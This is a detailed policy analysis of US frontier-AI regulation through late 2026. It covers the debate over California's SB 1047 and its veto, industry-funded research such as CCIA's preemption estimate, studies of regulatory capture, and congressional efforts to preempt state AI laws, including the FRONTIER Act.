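Y Combinator falsely claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Until August, the bill would have required developers to certify their safety work to the state under penalty of perjury, but a person commits perjury in California only by stating as true something they know is false. Wiener and Brookings both pointed out that an honest mistake or a wrong forecast would not have qualified. In June, Andreessen Horowitz had more accurately warned of jail for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the state.

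Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a better argument in its August letter, writing that executives would have to swear to estimates of uncertain risks, would fear prosecution if they left one out, and would therefore list so many dangers that the documents would become useless. Brookings also recorded a worry that an ambitious prosecutor could misuse the perjury provision. After the August amendments replaced perjury with civil liability, the bill no longer supported the warning about jail.

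The claim about open models is harder to judge. Opponents said that the shutdown and testing rules could amount to a ban, because a developer cannot switch off a model that others have downloaded. Wiener replied that the shutdown rule had never applied to models outside a developer's control, and that he had amended the bill on 20 June to make this "crystal clear". Brookings found the June text less clear. The text limited the duty to modified versions and copies "controlled by a developer", but it also listed "a covered model" with no such limit. Li's reading was therefore possible. The final text removed the ambiguity, so the shutdown rule could no longer have banned open models.

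The duty of reasonable care could still have stopped some releases. A developer had to consider what others might do to its model, and Brookings noted that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If a future open model could help someone build a biological weapon, a jury might well have decided that releasing it without restrictions was careless. Meta and the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta, IBM and many start-ups, therefore had reason to worry. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that the coalition complained the bill would penalise companies for opening up their models. But the restriction applied only to models that exceeded the thresholds and posed an unreasonable risk. According to Wiener, no model released by July 2024 had been trained with 10^26 operations.

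SB 1047 placed its duties on a "developer", meaning a company that trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the threshold. Start-ups that only built products on other companies' models were exempt, as they are under SB 53. The bill's opponents relied on a misreading of how it applied to start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would fall under the law.

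The firm also counted at least three existing models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations and predicted that the number covered would triple within a year. The three were Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, by estimate, OpenAI's GPT-4, none of which came from a small business. The bill applied that threshold to the computing power used to fine-tune an already covered model, but the firm counted whole training runs, so its figure does not show how many companies the bill would have reached.

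Wiener, too, overstated his case when he wrote that start-ups were not covered. Andreessen Horowitz said that several companies in its portfolio had raised well over $100 million to pay for training, and a young company that spent that much on one model would have had the same duties as Google. Start-ups could also have suffered indirectly if companies had released fewer open models for them to build on. But neither point supports Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, whose title treats the bill as a threat to the state's whole technology sector.

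Other objections had a firmer basis in the text:

- In the version of 16 May, a company could alter another company's model indefinitely while the original developer kept the liability. Brookings called this a real problem, and the fine-tuning threshold addressed it.
- Auditors had no agreed tests to apply. Andreessen Horowitz complained that there were no standard measures of AI safety, and Brookings agreed that methods for finding out what a model can do were still developing.
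- Wiener said that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California. The firm replied that the text contained no such condition, and the final definition of a developer does not mention California at all. A court would have had to decide how far the law reached.

Wiener also misdescribed an important part of his own bill when he told the two firms on 1 July that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe occurred. According to Brookings, until the bill was amended in August, it allowed the state to sue over careless safety practices before any harm occurred.

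The dispute over how to describe the bill also limits what polls can show. Transformer reported that polls suggested 77% of Californians supported the bill, but it didn't give the questions or the sponsors. Most respondents probably learned about SB 1047 from the pollster's summary. A summary that mentions safety tests for models costing over $100 million will probably get different answers from one that mentions new penalties for software developers, so the 77% is weak evidence of informed support.

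### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his three-page letter to the Senate, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he repeated none of the claims about jail, open models or start-ups. He mainly objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous.

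This argument is nearly the opposite of the complaint that the bill covered companies that were too small. The bill's text also supported the argument. Starting in 2027, the state could have lowered the compute threshold, but a newly trained model that cost less than $100 million would have stayed outside the law however dangerous it was. Wiener had added that cost condition to reassure start-ups.

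Newsom also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model. He wrote that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions", whether or not a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. European companies had made a similar argument when they asked the EU to regulate applications instead of models. The argument fits harms that depend on the application, such as those from an employer's use of a recruitment tool. It fits less well when a model can explain how to make a pathogen, because a malicious user could endanger people through any product that contains the model. The bill's tests concerned only risks of the second kind.

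Newsom's remaining objection was that the rules did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. He pointed to work on risk by the federal AI Safety Institute and state agencies, and to more than a dozen narrower AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days. He also said California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against curtailing innovation. Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

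Newsom did not accept the broader case against state regulation. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he called for safety protocols with "severe consequences for bad actors". He also rejected the argument that the state had no role in risks to national security. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

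## Industry-funded think tanks and research

Much of the argument against state and frontier AI rules comes from think tanks, university centres and the research staff of trade associations, because economists and policy scholars are harder to dismiss than companies that can be accused of protecting their profits. Some of these organisations take money from technology companies, and others rely mainly on donors who favour light regulation in general.

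### From grant to hearing

Typically, an industry donor gives an institute a general grant, and one of the institute's scholars publishes a paper and then a short version as an op-ed. A legislative committee that wants a witness on that side invites the scholar to testify, and lawmakers can cite the paper as expert research. Few people who hear the argument learn who funded the institute. The House of Representatives requires private witnesses to disclose federal grants and foreign-government payments related to a hearing's subject, but not corporate donations. Newspapers set their own disclosure rules for op-eds. Fei-Fei Li's article against SB 1047 did not mention that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company.

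Trade associations employ both economists and lobbyists, so they can produce research and lobby with it themselves. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion. It was published on 28 November 2025, while Congress was considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill. CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, covered the post and noted that CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. In December S&P Global (2025) repeated the figure as the saving from a ten-year pause on state laws, although Wagener had written about preemption. A year later Broadband Breakfast was still citing it, in a preview of a panel with CCIA's president. CCIA also argues its case directly to legislative committees, as it did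 in March 2026 at a Connecticut hearing on the state's broad AI bill.

Groups also cite other groups' studies. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, cited a projection by the Common Sense Institute that Colorado's AI law would cost the state 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output. That law covers algorithmic discrimination, so the projection doesn't show what a law on frontier AI would cost. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, quoted a director of the International Center for Law and Economics on the "substantial costs" of a patchwork of state laws. Americans for Prosperity's *Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) added that consumers ultimately pay these costs through higher prices. A lawmaker who hears this argument four times in a month may mistake it for four separate findings.

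### What is known about the funders

Trade groups are the easiest to identify as industry-funded, since companies pay for them by design. Chamber of Progress lists its corporate partners on its website. The amount each company pays usually stays private, and Google's $7 million to CCIA in 2024 is known only from California's lobbying filings. The American Edge Project, an advocacy coalition that warns against overregulating American technology companies, received money from Facebook (now Meta) from its early days. It does not have to name its other donors.

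Less is public about the research institutes' funding. The industrialist Charles Koch co-founded the libertarian Cato Institute in the 1970s, and his foundations have long supported the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Both institutes opposed much government regulation well before AI became a political issue. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) publishes a list of supporters that includes technology companies. The R Street Institute favours free markets, and the Abundance Institute was founded after ChatGPT's release to promote new technologies. Both are charities and do not have to disclose gifts from companies to the public.

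Support for limiting state AI laws extends beyond the libertarian institutes. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank close to centrist Democrats, published *The Case for a Targeted AI Moratorium* in 2025. The paper called for federal rules on transparency and abusive uses, and warned that "heavy-handed regulation" would stifle experiments with AI. This position is narrower than opposing all AI rules, a distinction readers could not draw from a list of corporate donors.

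### The $600 billion estimate

Wagener's total combines $39 billion from cheaper federal contracts with $561 billion from extra tax revenue. To estimate the tax revenue, he started with a forecast that AI will raise US gross domestic product (GDP) by 1.5% by 2035. He spread that gain evenly over ten years, so that AI adds 0.15% to GDP in 2026, 0.30% in 2027 and so on, up to 1.5%, or $659 billion, in 2035. He then multiplied the total extra output, about $3.24 trillion, by 17.3%, the average share of GDP that the federal government collects in revenue.

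The arithmetic is correct, and the revenue share matches the 50-year average in the Congressional Budget Office (CBO)'s *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). CBO expects the share to be slightly higher by 2036, at 17.8%, which would raise the result only to about $577 billion.

The result depends far more on what Wagener compared. He took the 1.5% from *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Arnon compared an economy that adopts AI with one that has no AI. He based the speed of adoption on the spread of earlier technologies, such as personal computers and cloud computing, and did not estimate how state laws would affect it. In his table, Wagener presents the whole difference as the effect of preemption, as if state laws would otherwise eliminate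 all of AI's contribution to growth for ten years.

In his own text, he made the weaker claim that without preemption adoption "would likely slow significantly", which would push most of the benefits beyond the ten-year budget window. He wrote that adoption might slow because developers would spend time on state-specific features, each state would become a smaller market, and the risk of lawsuits would raise insurance costs. Those effects are plausible, but he did not measure any of them. In the procurement part of the same estimate, he assumed that preemption would raise AI adoption by 20%. The table below applies that figure, and some others, to his calculation.

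| Assumption about state laws or AI's growth | Extra tax revenue from preemption, 2026–2035 |
|---|---|
| Without preemption, AI adds nothing to GDP (Wagener's table) | $561 billion |
| The same, with Arnon's slower growth in the early years | About $500 billion |
| Preemption makes AI's effect on GDP 20% larger | $112 billion |
| State laws delay AI's effect on GDP by one year | $97 billion |
| Preemption makes AI's effect on GDP 5% larger | $28 billion |

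With the 20% assumption in both parts, the total falls from $600 billion to about $151 billion. Even that rests on an assumption for which Wagener offered no evidence. Arnon gave a "very preliminary" estimate that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years. Deficits also depend on spending, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but Wagener attributes more to preemption alone than Arnon expects from all of AI.

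Wagener called his estimate cautious because he had used the lowest of four forecasts of AI's effect on the economy. The forecast was cautious, but the method is flawed because its result depends on how much one expects from AI and hardly at all on what the state laws contain. With Goldman Sachs's figure of $4.5 trillion a year by 2035, the same method would credit preemption with about $3.8 trillion in tax revenue, twice the federal deficit that CBO projects for 2026. In Brookings' broader analysis of AI and the federal budget, *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, the assumed rate of GDP growth likewise had by far the largest effect on projected deficits.

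Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had valued the same policy at up to $269 billion, including a tax gain of $204 billion. In that May paper he used a much more optimistic forecast, 0.4 percentage points of extra growth a year, but counted the first year's $120 billion of extra output ten times instead of letting the gains accumulate. In November he assumed slower growth but let the gains accumulate, and the tax figure nearly tripled. He also cut the procurement saving from $65 billion to $39 billion, because he now assumed that AI makes workers 15% more productive instead of 25%.

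For the procurement figure, Wagener multiplied the 15% by the 20% rise in adoption to get a 3% productivity gain on $1.3 trillion of professional services. This calculation is correct if another 20 in every 100 workers start using AI. If adoption instead rises by a fifth, from 50% to 60%, only another 10 in every 100 do, and the saving halves to about $20 billion.

CBO's February 2026 baseline, published after Wagener's post, makes his calculation harder to repeat. It already includes faster productivity growth from AI, and it reflects the laws in place in early December 2025, when Congress had not preempted the states. Adding AI's full gain to that baseline would count some of it twice.

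The estimate also has little bearing on frontier AI rules. Wagener warned that a contractor might have to certify one model for California and another for New York, but those states' frontier laws require no such certificate and do not apply to a consulting firm that merely uses a model. He also left out any savings from harm the state laws might prevent, and the cost of complying with a federal standard that replaced them. CCIA did publish the year-by-year table and the sources, so readers can redo the calculation, which many lobbying figures do not allow.

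### Studies of regulatory capture in AI policy

Economists use "regulatory capture" for cases where an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of it in AI policy. It defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, lobbying that leads to good policy is not capture.

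Researchers interviewed 17 experts from government, universities and civil society in January and February 2024, and asked how industry was influencing American policy on general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academics in 10, and companies' control of information in 9. Only four experts called donations and gifts an important channel, but the interviews took place before the super PAC Leading the Future existed.

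Most of the experts worried that capture would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using AI rules against competitors. Most did not think American AI policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues caution against claiming so. Their sample was small and not random, and they did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the counts reflect what informed outsiders believed, not how often each method worked. RAND, a research institute, produced the study with funding from "gifts from RAND supporters", whom it does not name. Research funded by safety-aligned donors raises the same questions about disclosure.

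An article on the R Street Institute's website uses the theory of regulatory capture to argue against safety rules. It applies the economist Bruce Yandle's "Bootlegger and Baptist" model, named after two groups that gained from bans on alcohol sales: Baptists who believed in the bans and bootleggers who profited from them. In the article, sincere safety advocates are the Baptists, and large AI companies are the bootleggers, who want costly rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. The article recommends private governance through insurers and voluntary standards bodies instead, and does not mention who funds R Street. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, similarly warns that legislators who rush to regulate must rely on dominant technology companies for expertise.

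The dependence on company expertise is real, and one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought large companies might like to write their existing practices into law to force competitors to match them. But the model predicts that large developers will support strict rules, and no large technology company publicly supported SB 1047. Anthropic's support for later state laws fits the model better, although those laws put their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so they are a poor way to burden start-ups.

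*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for "information capture", in which companies gain control over a decision by flooding regulators with technical material. The researchers collected public comments on 40 federal requests for input on AI, kept the 2,664 most substantial, and used language models to extract the evidence each one cited. They found little sign of information capture. Comments from businesses contained less evidence than comments of the same length from other groups, while universities, governments and civil society cited more research and law.

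The findings of Tran and colleagues are good evidence against one theory of how companies win, but they reveal little about influence through think tanks. The study sorted commenters by the organisation they wrote for, not by who funds it, so an industry-funded institute would not count as a business. It also excluded reports attached to comments, where a commissioned study would often appear. It did not examine private meetings or whether the agencies followed the advice.

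*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) compared AI papers funded by large technology companies with publicly funded and unfunded ones. Other researchers cited the company-funded papers more, and those papers relied more on a narrow set of recent work. The company-funded papers may be cited more simply because companies pick strong researchers. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes a more basic problem, which is that technology companies own much of the data scientists would need to study the effects of the companies' products, so they can influence even research they don't fund.

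### Whether money changes what scholars write

Funded scholars commonly reply that donors seek out people who already agree with them. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees likewise said that industry can support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs". Cato, for example, argued against regulation for decades before anyone trained a frontier model, so AI companies' money cannot explain its general outlook. The American Edge Project has no such record from before Facebook funded it.

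People also choose convenient evidence without being paid to. Tran and colleagues cite work by Furnas and colleagues, who found that congressional committees and think tanks aligned with different parties cite largely different research. Only 5% of the papers were cited by both sides.

Even if donors change nobody's mind, their money can pay for more papers, more staff and more trips to hearings, so that lawmakers hear one view more often than its support among experts justifies. Wei and colleagues make this point about professorships and advisory boards, which can favour industry's views even when nobody interferes with the research.

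To test whether funding changes opinions, a researcher could compare what scholars wrote before and after their first industry grant with the work of similar scholars who received none. If only the funded group moved towards the donor's position, it would be less plausible that donors merely pick scholars who already agree with them. Cases where a donor's interests conflict with an institute's principles would be even stronger evidence. For example, a libertarian institute funded partly by AI companies would show some independence if it opposed public subsidies for their data centres. If it usually defended states' powers but made an exception for AI laws, that would raise doubts about its independence, though it could argue that Congress should regulate a national market. Researchers could also check whether grantees change their position when a company changes its mind about a bill.

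Each of these comparisons needs the date and size of every grant. Researchers can collect some of this information for scientific papers, as *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* did from authors' affiliations and acknowledgements. There is no common rule for naming funders in policy papers and testimony, so outsiders can rarely collect the same information for think tanks.

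## The push to block state AI laws from Washington, 2025–2026

Industry economists and think tanks published estimates of what state AI laws would cost while Congress was deciding whether to override those laws. Republicans first tried to pass a ten-year moratorium in the summer of 2025, then tried to override the laws through the annual defence bill. After both attempts failed, President Trump issued an executive order. Since June 2026, the main effort has been a bipartisan House proposal that combines preemption with federal duties for frontier developers. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state laws.

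### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending bill, in May 2025. Section 43201(c) of the original text would have stopped states and their cities from enforcing laws on AI models and systems for ten years. Hung (2026) cites Portland's limits on facial recognition as an example of the local rules at risk. The House passed the bill by a single vote on 22 May.

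A budget bill of this kind needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. But its provisions must affect federal spending or revenue, and a ban on state laws does neither by itself. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ban to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which gives states $42.5 billion to extend fast internet. The bill would have added $500 million to BEAD on condition that states taking the money suspended their AI laws. The Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank close to the Democrats that opposed the moratorium, argued that the revised wording probably put the whole $42.5 billion at risk, so a state that kept enforcing its AI laws could have lost grants it was already counting on.

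The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to pass the moratorium. Think-tank writers argued for it publicly. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a group that campaigns for AI rules, cited two of their articles in its report on the moratorium. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute co-wrote one for the legal site Lawfare, citing 1,000 state AI bills as the reason for Congress to act. The other, in Reason, called a ten-year pause "the smart move". The moratorium covered all kinds of state AI laws, not only those on frontier AI.

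This breadth drew many opponents. A critical analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee's website argued that the definition of an AI system covered "nearly everything a modern computer can do", from facial recognition to financial risk models. The text seemed to protect lawsuits under ordinary state law, but the analysis concluded that this exception would save nothing. This was the harshest reading of the exception, and courts might have been more generous.

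Members of the coalition objected for different reasons. Forty attorneys general from both parties would have lost laws they enforce. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, defended their states' right to legislate. Child-safety groups feared losing state rules on chatbots and sexual deepfakes. On the Republican right, Senator Josh Hawley distrusted the large technology companies, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she would have voted against the House bill if she had known about the clause.

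Cruz tried to save the moratorium through a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. Their amendment cut the ban to five years and exempted state laws on children's safety and the use of a person's likeness, if those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. That condition could have defeated the exemptions, since a company could argue in court that almost any safety duty was a disproportionate burden. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day. She said that until Congress had passed its own online safety and privacy laws, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens".

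On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed, as did many senators who wanted some kind of preemption. One of them was Marsha Blackburn, whose own framework, according to a summary from her office, would preempt state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk but put federal duties in their place.

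### Pressure without a statute

The idea returned within weeks. In September 2025 Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), which combined a temporary moratorium with a federal action plan. By 17 November House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, as the Center for American Progress noted in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025). Congress passes that defence bill every year, and members find it hard to vote against it over one clause. The leaders dropped the plan in early December after members of both parties objected.

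Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD money not spent on building networks, which brought back the financial pressure of the failed moratorium. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the argument of Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order relies on lawsuits, which courts decide, and on the threat of withholding money, and does not claim to strike down any state law directly.

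The administration also lobbied legislatures directly. In February 2026 a Utah bill, HB 286, by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote, but it died in the Senate. The letter probably carried more weight in Republican-controlled Utah than it would have in California or New York.

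Colorado also backed down. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, which covered algorithmic discrimination. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that it removed many safety and testing requirements. The federal lawsuit cannot fully explain the retreat, because legislators had postponed the original act and were debating how to soften it before the Justice Department sued.

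On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework had no legal force unless Congress enacted legislation. EPIC described it as "light on protection". Matt Schruers, president of the trade group CCIA, welcomed it and said an overly restrictive approach "may invite legal challenge".

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed another route on 1 July. It voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Under the established doctrine of implied preemption, a state law yields if a company cannot obey both it and a federal law, or if it obstructs the federal law, even when Congress never mentioned preemption. But a court needs a federal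 rule that the state law conflicts with, and Congress has passed no frontier AI law. EPIC replied in July that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement gives an agency's view of the law, which a court may reject.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred state laws on the development of AI models for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Unlike the moratorium, it paired this ban with federal safety measures. Large frontier developers would have had to write and follow risk plans and report serious incidents, and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)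 would have received $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The duties on frontier developers would also have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

Trahan had to defend the draft to her own side. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called it "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". Progressives in Massachusetts pressed her to change it, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Public Citizen overstated industry support, since Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found industry groups among the draft's opponents, alongside civil-society and labour groups. Trahan's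 office argued in a question-and-answer paper (2026) that state attorneys general would help enforce the single standard, so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure".

The two sponsors then rewrote the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), and introduced it on 23 July with two more Democrats and two more Republicans. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is in several respects stricter than the state laws it would displace:

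- It sorts companies by what they spend on AI as well as by revenue. A "large" frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" one the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.
- Large developers must publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements and hire an independent auditor every year. Very large ones must also pay a federally licensed body to assess, at least every six months, whether their safeguards are adequate.
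- Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a report 30 days late could cost up to $30 million.
- The commerce secretary may suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. No other federal official, including the president, may restrict a model on that ground unless a law expressly refers to this power.

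A company that cared only about the burden of its duties could prefer the state laws to this bill. The bill's appeal to companies is Section 9(b), which would forbid states to adopt or enforce any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses and people who use AI, their protections for minors and control over their own AI purchases. The bar is therefore narrower than the one in the June draft, but it has no end date.

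A state could argue that the word "new" exempts laws already in force, such as California's SB 53. But the ban on "enforcing" suggests that the clause covers existing laws too, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's frontier law as the clause's targets. A court would probably side with the sponsors, although it might follow the bill's wording over the summary if the two conflicted.

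Section 9(d) widens the protection by defining a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size, and by applying the bar on state incident reporting to all AI models. A state could not demand incident reports from a company whose models fall below 10^26 operations, even though the federal reporting duty does not cover that company either. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly on the grounds that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, but California could not require their developers to report incidents. The federal government could not easily extend its own reporting duty to them, because the bill lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

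Section 9 also leaves a gap in timing because it contains no delay. Its bar on state laws would start when the act took effect, but developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and arrange audits. The federal channel for incident reports could take 180 days to open. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on AI auditing, praised the bill but asked Congress not to preempt state laws before the federal replacements are ready, in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, an archive of congressional press releases.

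Narrowing the preemption won over some critics. The consumer group Public Knowledge had objected to the June version and now backs the bill, according to Lori Trahan's office. Americans for Responsible Innovation still opposed the preemption clause and added, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. Members of the public could report safety incidents in confidence, but the bill, unlike the June draft, does not protect employees against retaliation. California's protections for employees would probably remain in force, because they fall outside the three areas in Section 9.

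### One audit duty under both versions

On 19 November 2026, after the elections, Trahan published a new summary that replaces the bar with floor preemption, which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal act. One law the change would affect is Illinois's requirement that large developers have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028.

Illinois applies its duty to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The federal audit depends mostly on AI spending. The table compares two invented companies that have each trained a model above 10^26 operations.

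| Company | Illinois law alone | July text, Section 9(b) | November floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 million yearly revenue, $900 million spent on AI in three years | Yearly audit | No audit | Illinois audit, if its law counts as more protective |
| $100 million yearly revenue, $2 billion spent on AI in three years | No audit | Federal audit | Federal audit |

The first company spends too little to count as large under the federal bill, and the July text would stop Illinois from auditing it. If federal law set only a floor, the Illinois audit could survive. The second company is not subject to Illinois's duty but is subject to the federal one. Because Illinois is stricter for one company and laxer for the other, someone would have to decide whether to judge its law "more protective" as a whole or company by company. Trahan has published no bill text that would settle this.

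For a company that both laws cover, the July and November texts differ when a state goes further. If Illinois began to require an audit every six months, the July text would void the requirement and the November version would keep it. California may soon go further. On 18 November Newsom released proposals for independent testing throughout a model's training and release, wider incident reporting, and a state power to order emergency shutdowns, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The July text would block the testing and reporting rules but might not block the shutdown power, since an order to switch off a model is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report.

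### The patchwork argument and the states' reply

Supporters of preemption argue that a company trains one model for the whole country and cannot sensibly train a different one for each state. If state rules conflict or keep changing, the company must either follow the strictest rules everywhere, which lets one legislature govern people who did not elect it, or withdraw from some states. Jay Obernolte presented the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent a patchwork of state laws and give developers "clear rules of the road" in his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. He also tied a national standard to American leadership in AI. Leading the Future campaigns for the same outcome, and CCIA cites its own disputed estimate of $600 billion in federal savings.

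Schruers gave the fullest version of this argument at a panel in Washington on 1 December, reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He said that states could define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most. As an example of conflicting rules, he cited online safety laws, some of which require a service to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal data it would need to do so. He said that "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the question was whether the country had a harmonised approach.

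His example describes a real problem, but the FRONTIER Act would not solve it, because the bill leaves the protection of minors to the states. The small-business argument is weak for frontier rules, whose main duties fall on large developers. The industry has a better case on incident reports, because a developer would have to deal with different state deadlines during an emergency.

The states' first response is that Congress has not acted. Fiefia, who sat on the same panel, called the states "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments federal lawmakers could copy. The FRONTIER Act's similarities to state laws support his argument. Its 72-hour deadline and its list of owners with stakes of 5% or more resemble New York's rules, its yearly audit resembles Illinois's, and much of its definition of catastrophic risk matches California's. If the ten-year moratorium had passed, Congress would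 have had fewer working laws to borrow from.

The states also argue that AI is changing too fast for their laws to be frozen. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the freeze proposed in the June draft. His objection applies more strongly to the FRONTIER Act as introduced, under which the bar on state laws would last until Congress repealed it. A state legislature can usually amend a law within a year or two, while Congress has not yet passed any law on frontier AI.

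Opponents also worry about how courts would read a preemption clause. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". A company facing any state AI rule could argue that the rule regulates development, and the state would have to pay to defend it even if the state won. The narrower July clause reduces this danger but does not remove it, since many rules for businesses that use AI also affect how developers build it.

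Butler accepted that one national law could bring consistency, but he wanted it to match the strongest state protections and leave direct contradictions to the ordinary rules on conflicts between state and federal law. Fiefia agreed that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That concession is in some tension with his own Utah bill, which regulated frontier developers, and is close to the division of responsibilities in the July text.

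Neither position gives the industry much reason to welcome a floor. A floor would override weaker state rules, which a developer that already meets a strict federal standard can meet at little extra cost, and would leave in place the stricter laws the industry wants gone. The industry would still gain something if state legislatures saw the federal act as sufficient and stopped writing their own laws. Schruers has not said publicly whether CCIA would accept a floor, and Broadband Breakfast noted that CCIA was not among the nine organisations Trahan's office quoted praising the July bill.

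### Where matters stand in December 2026

Democrats won both chambers in November and take control on 3 January 2027. Obernolte has not signed on to Trahan's changes, and she may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement.

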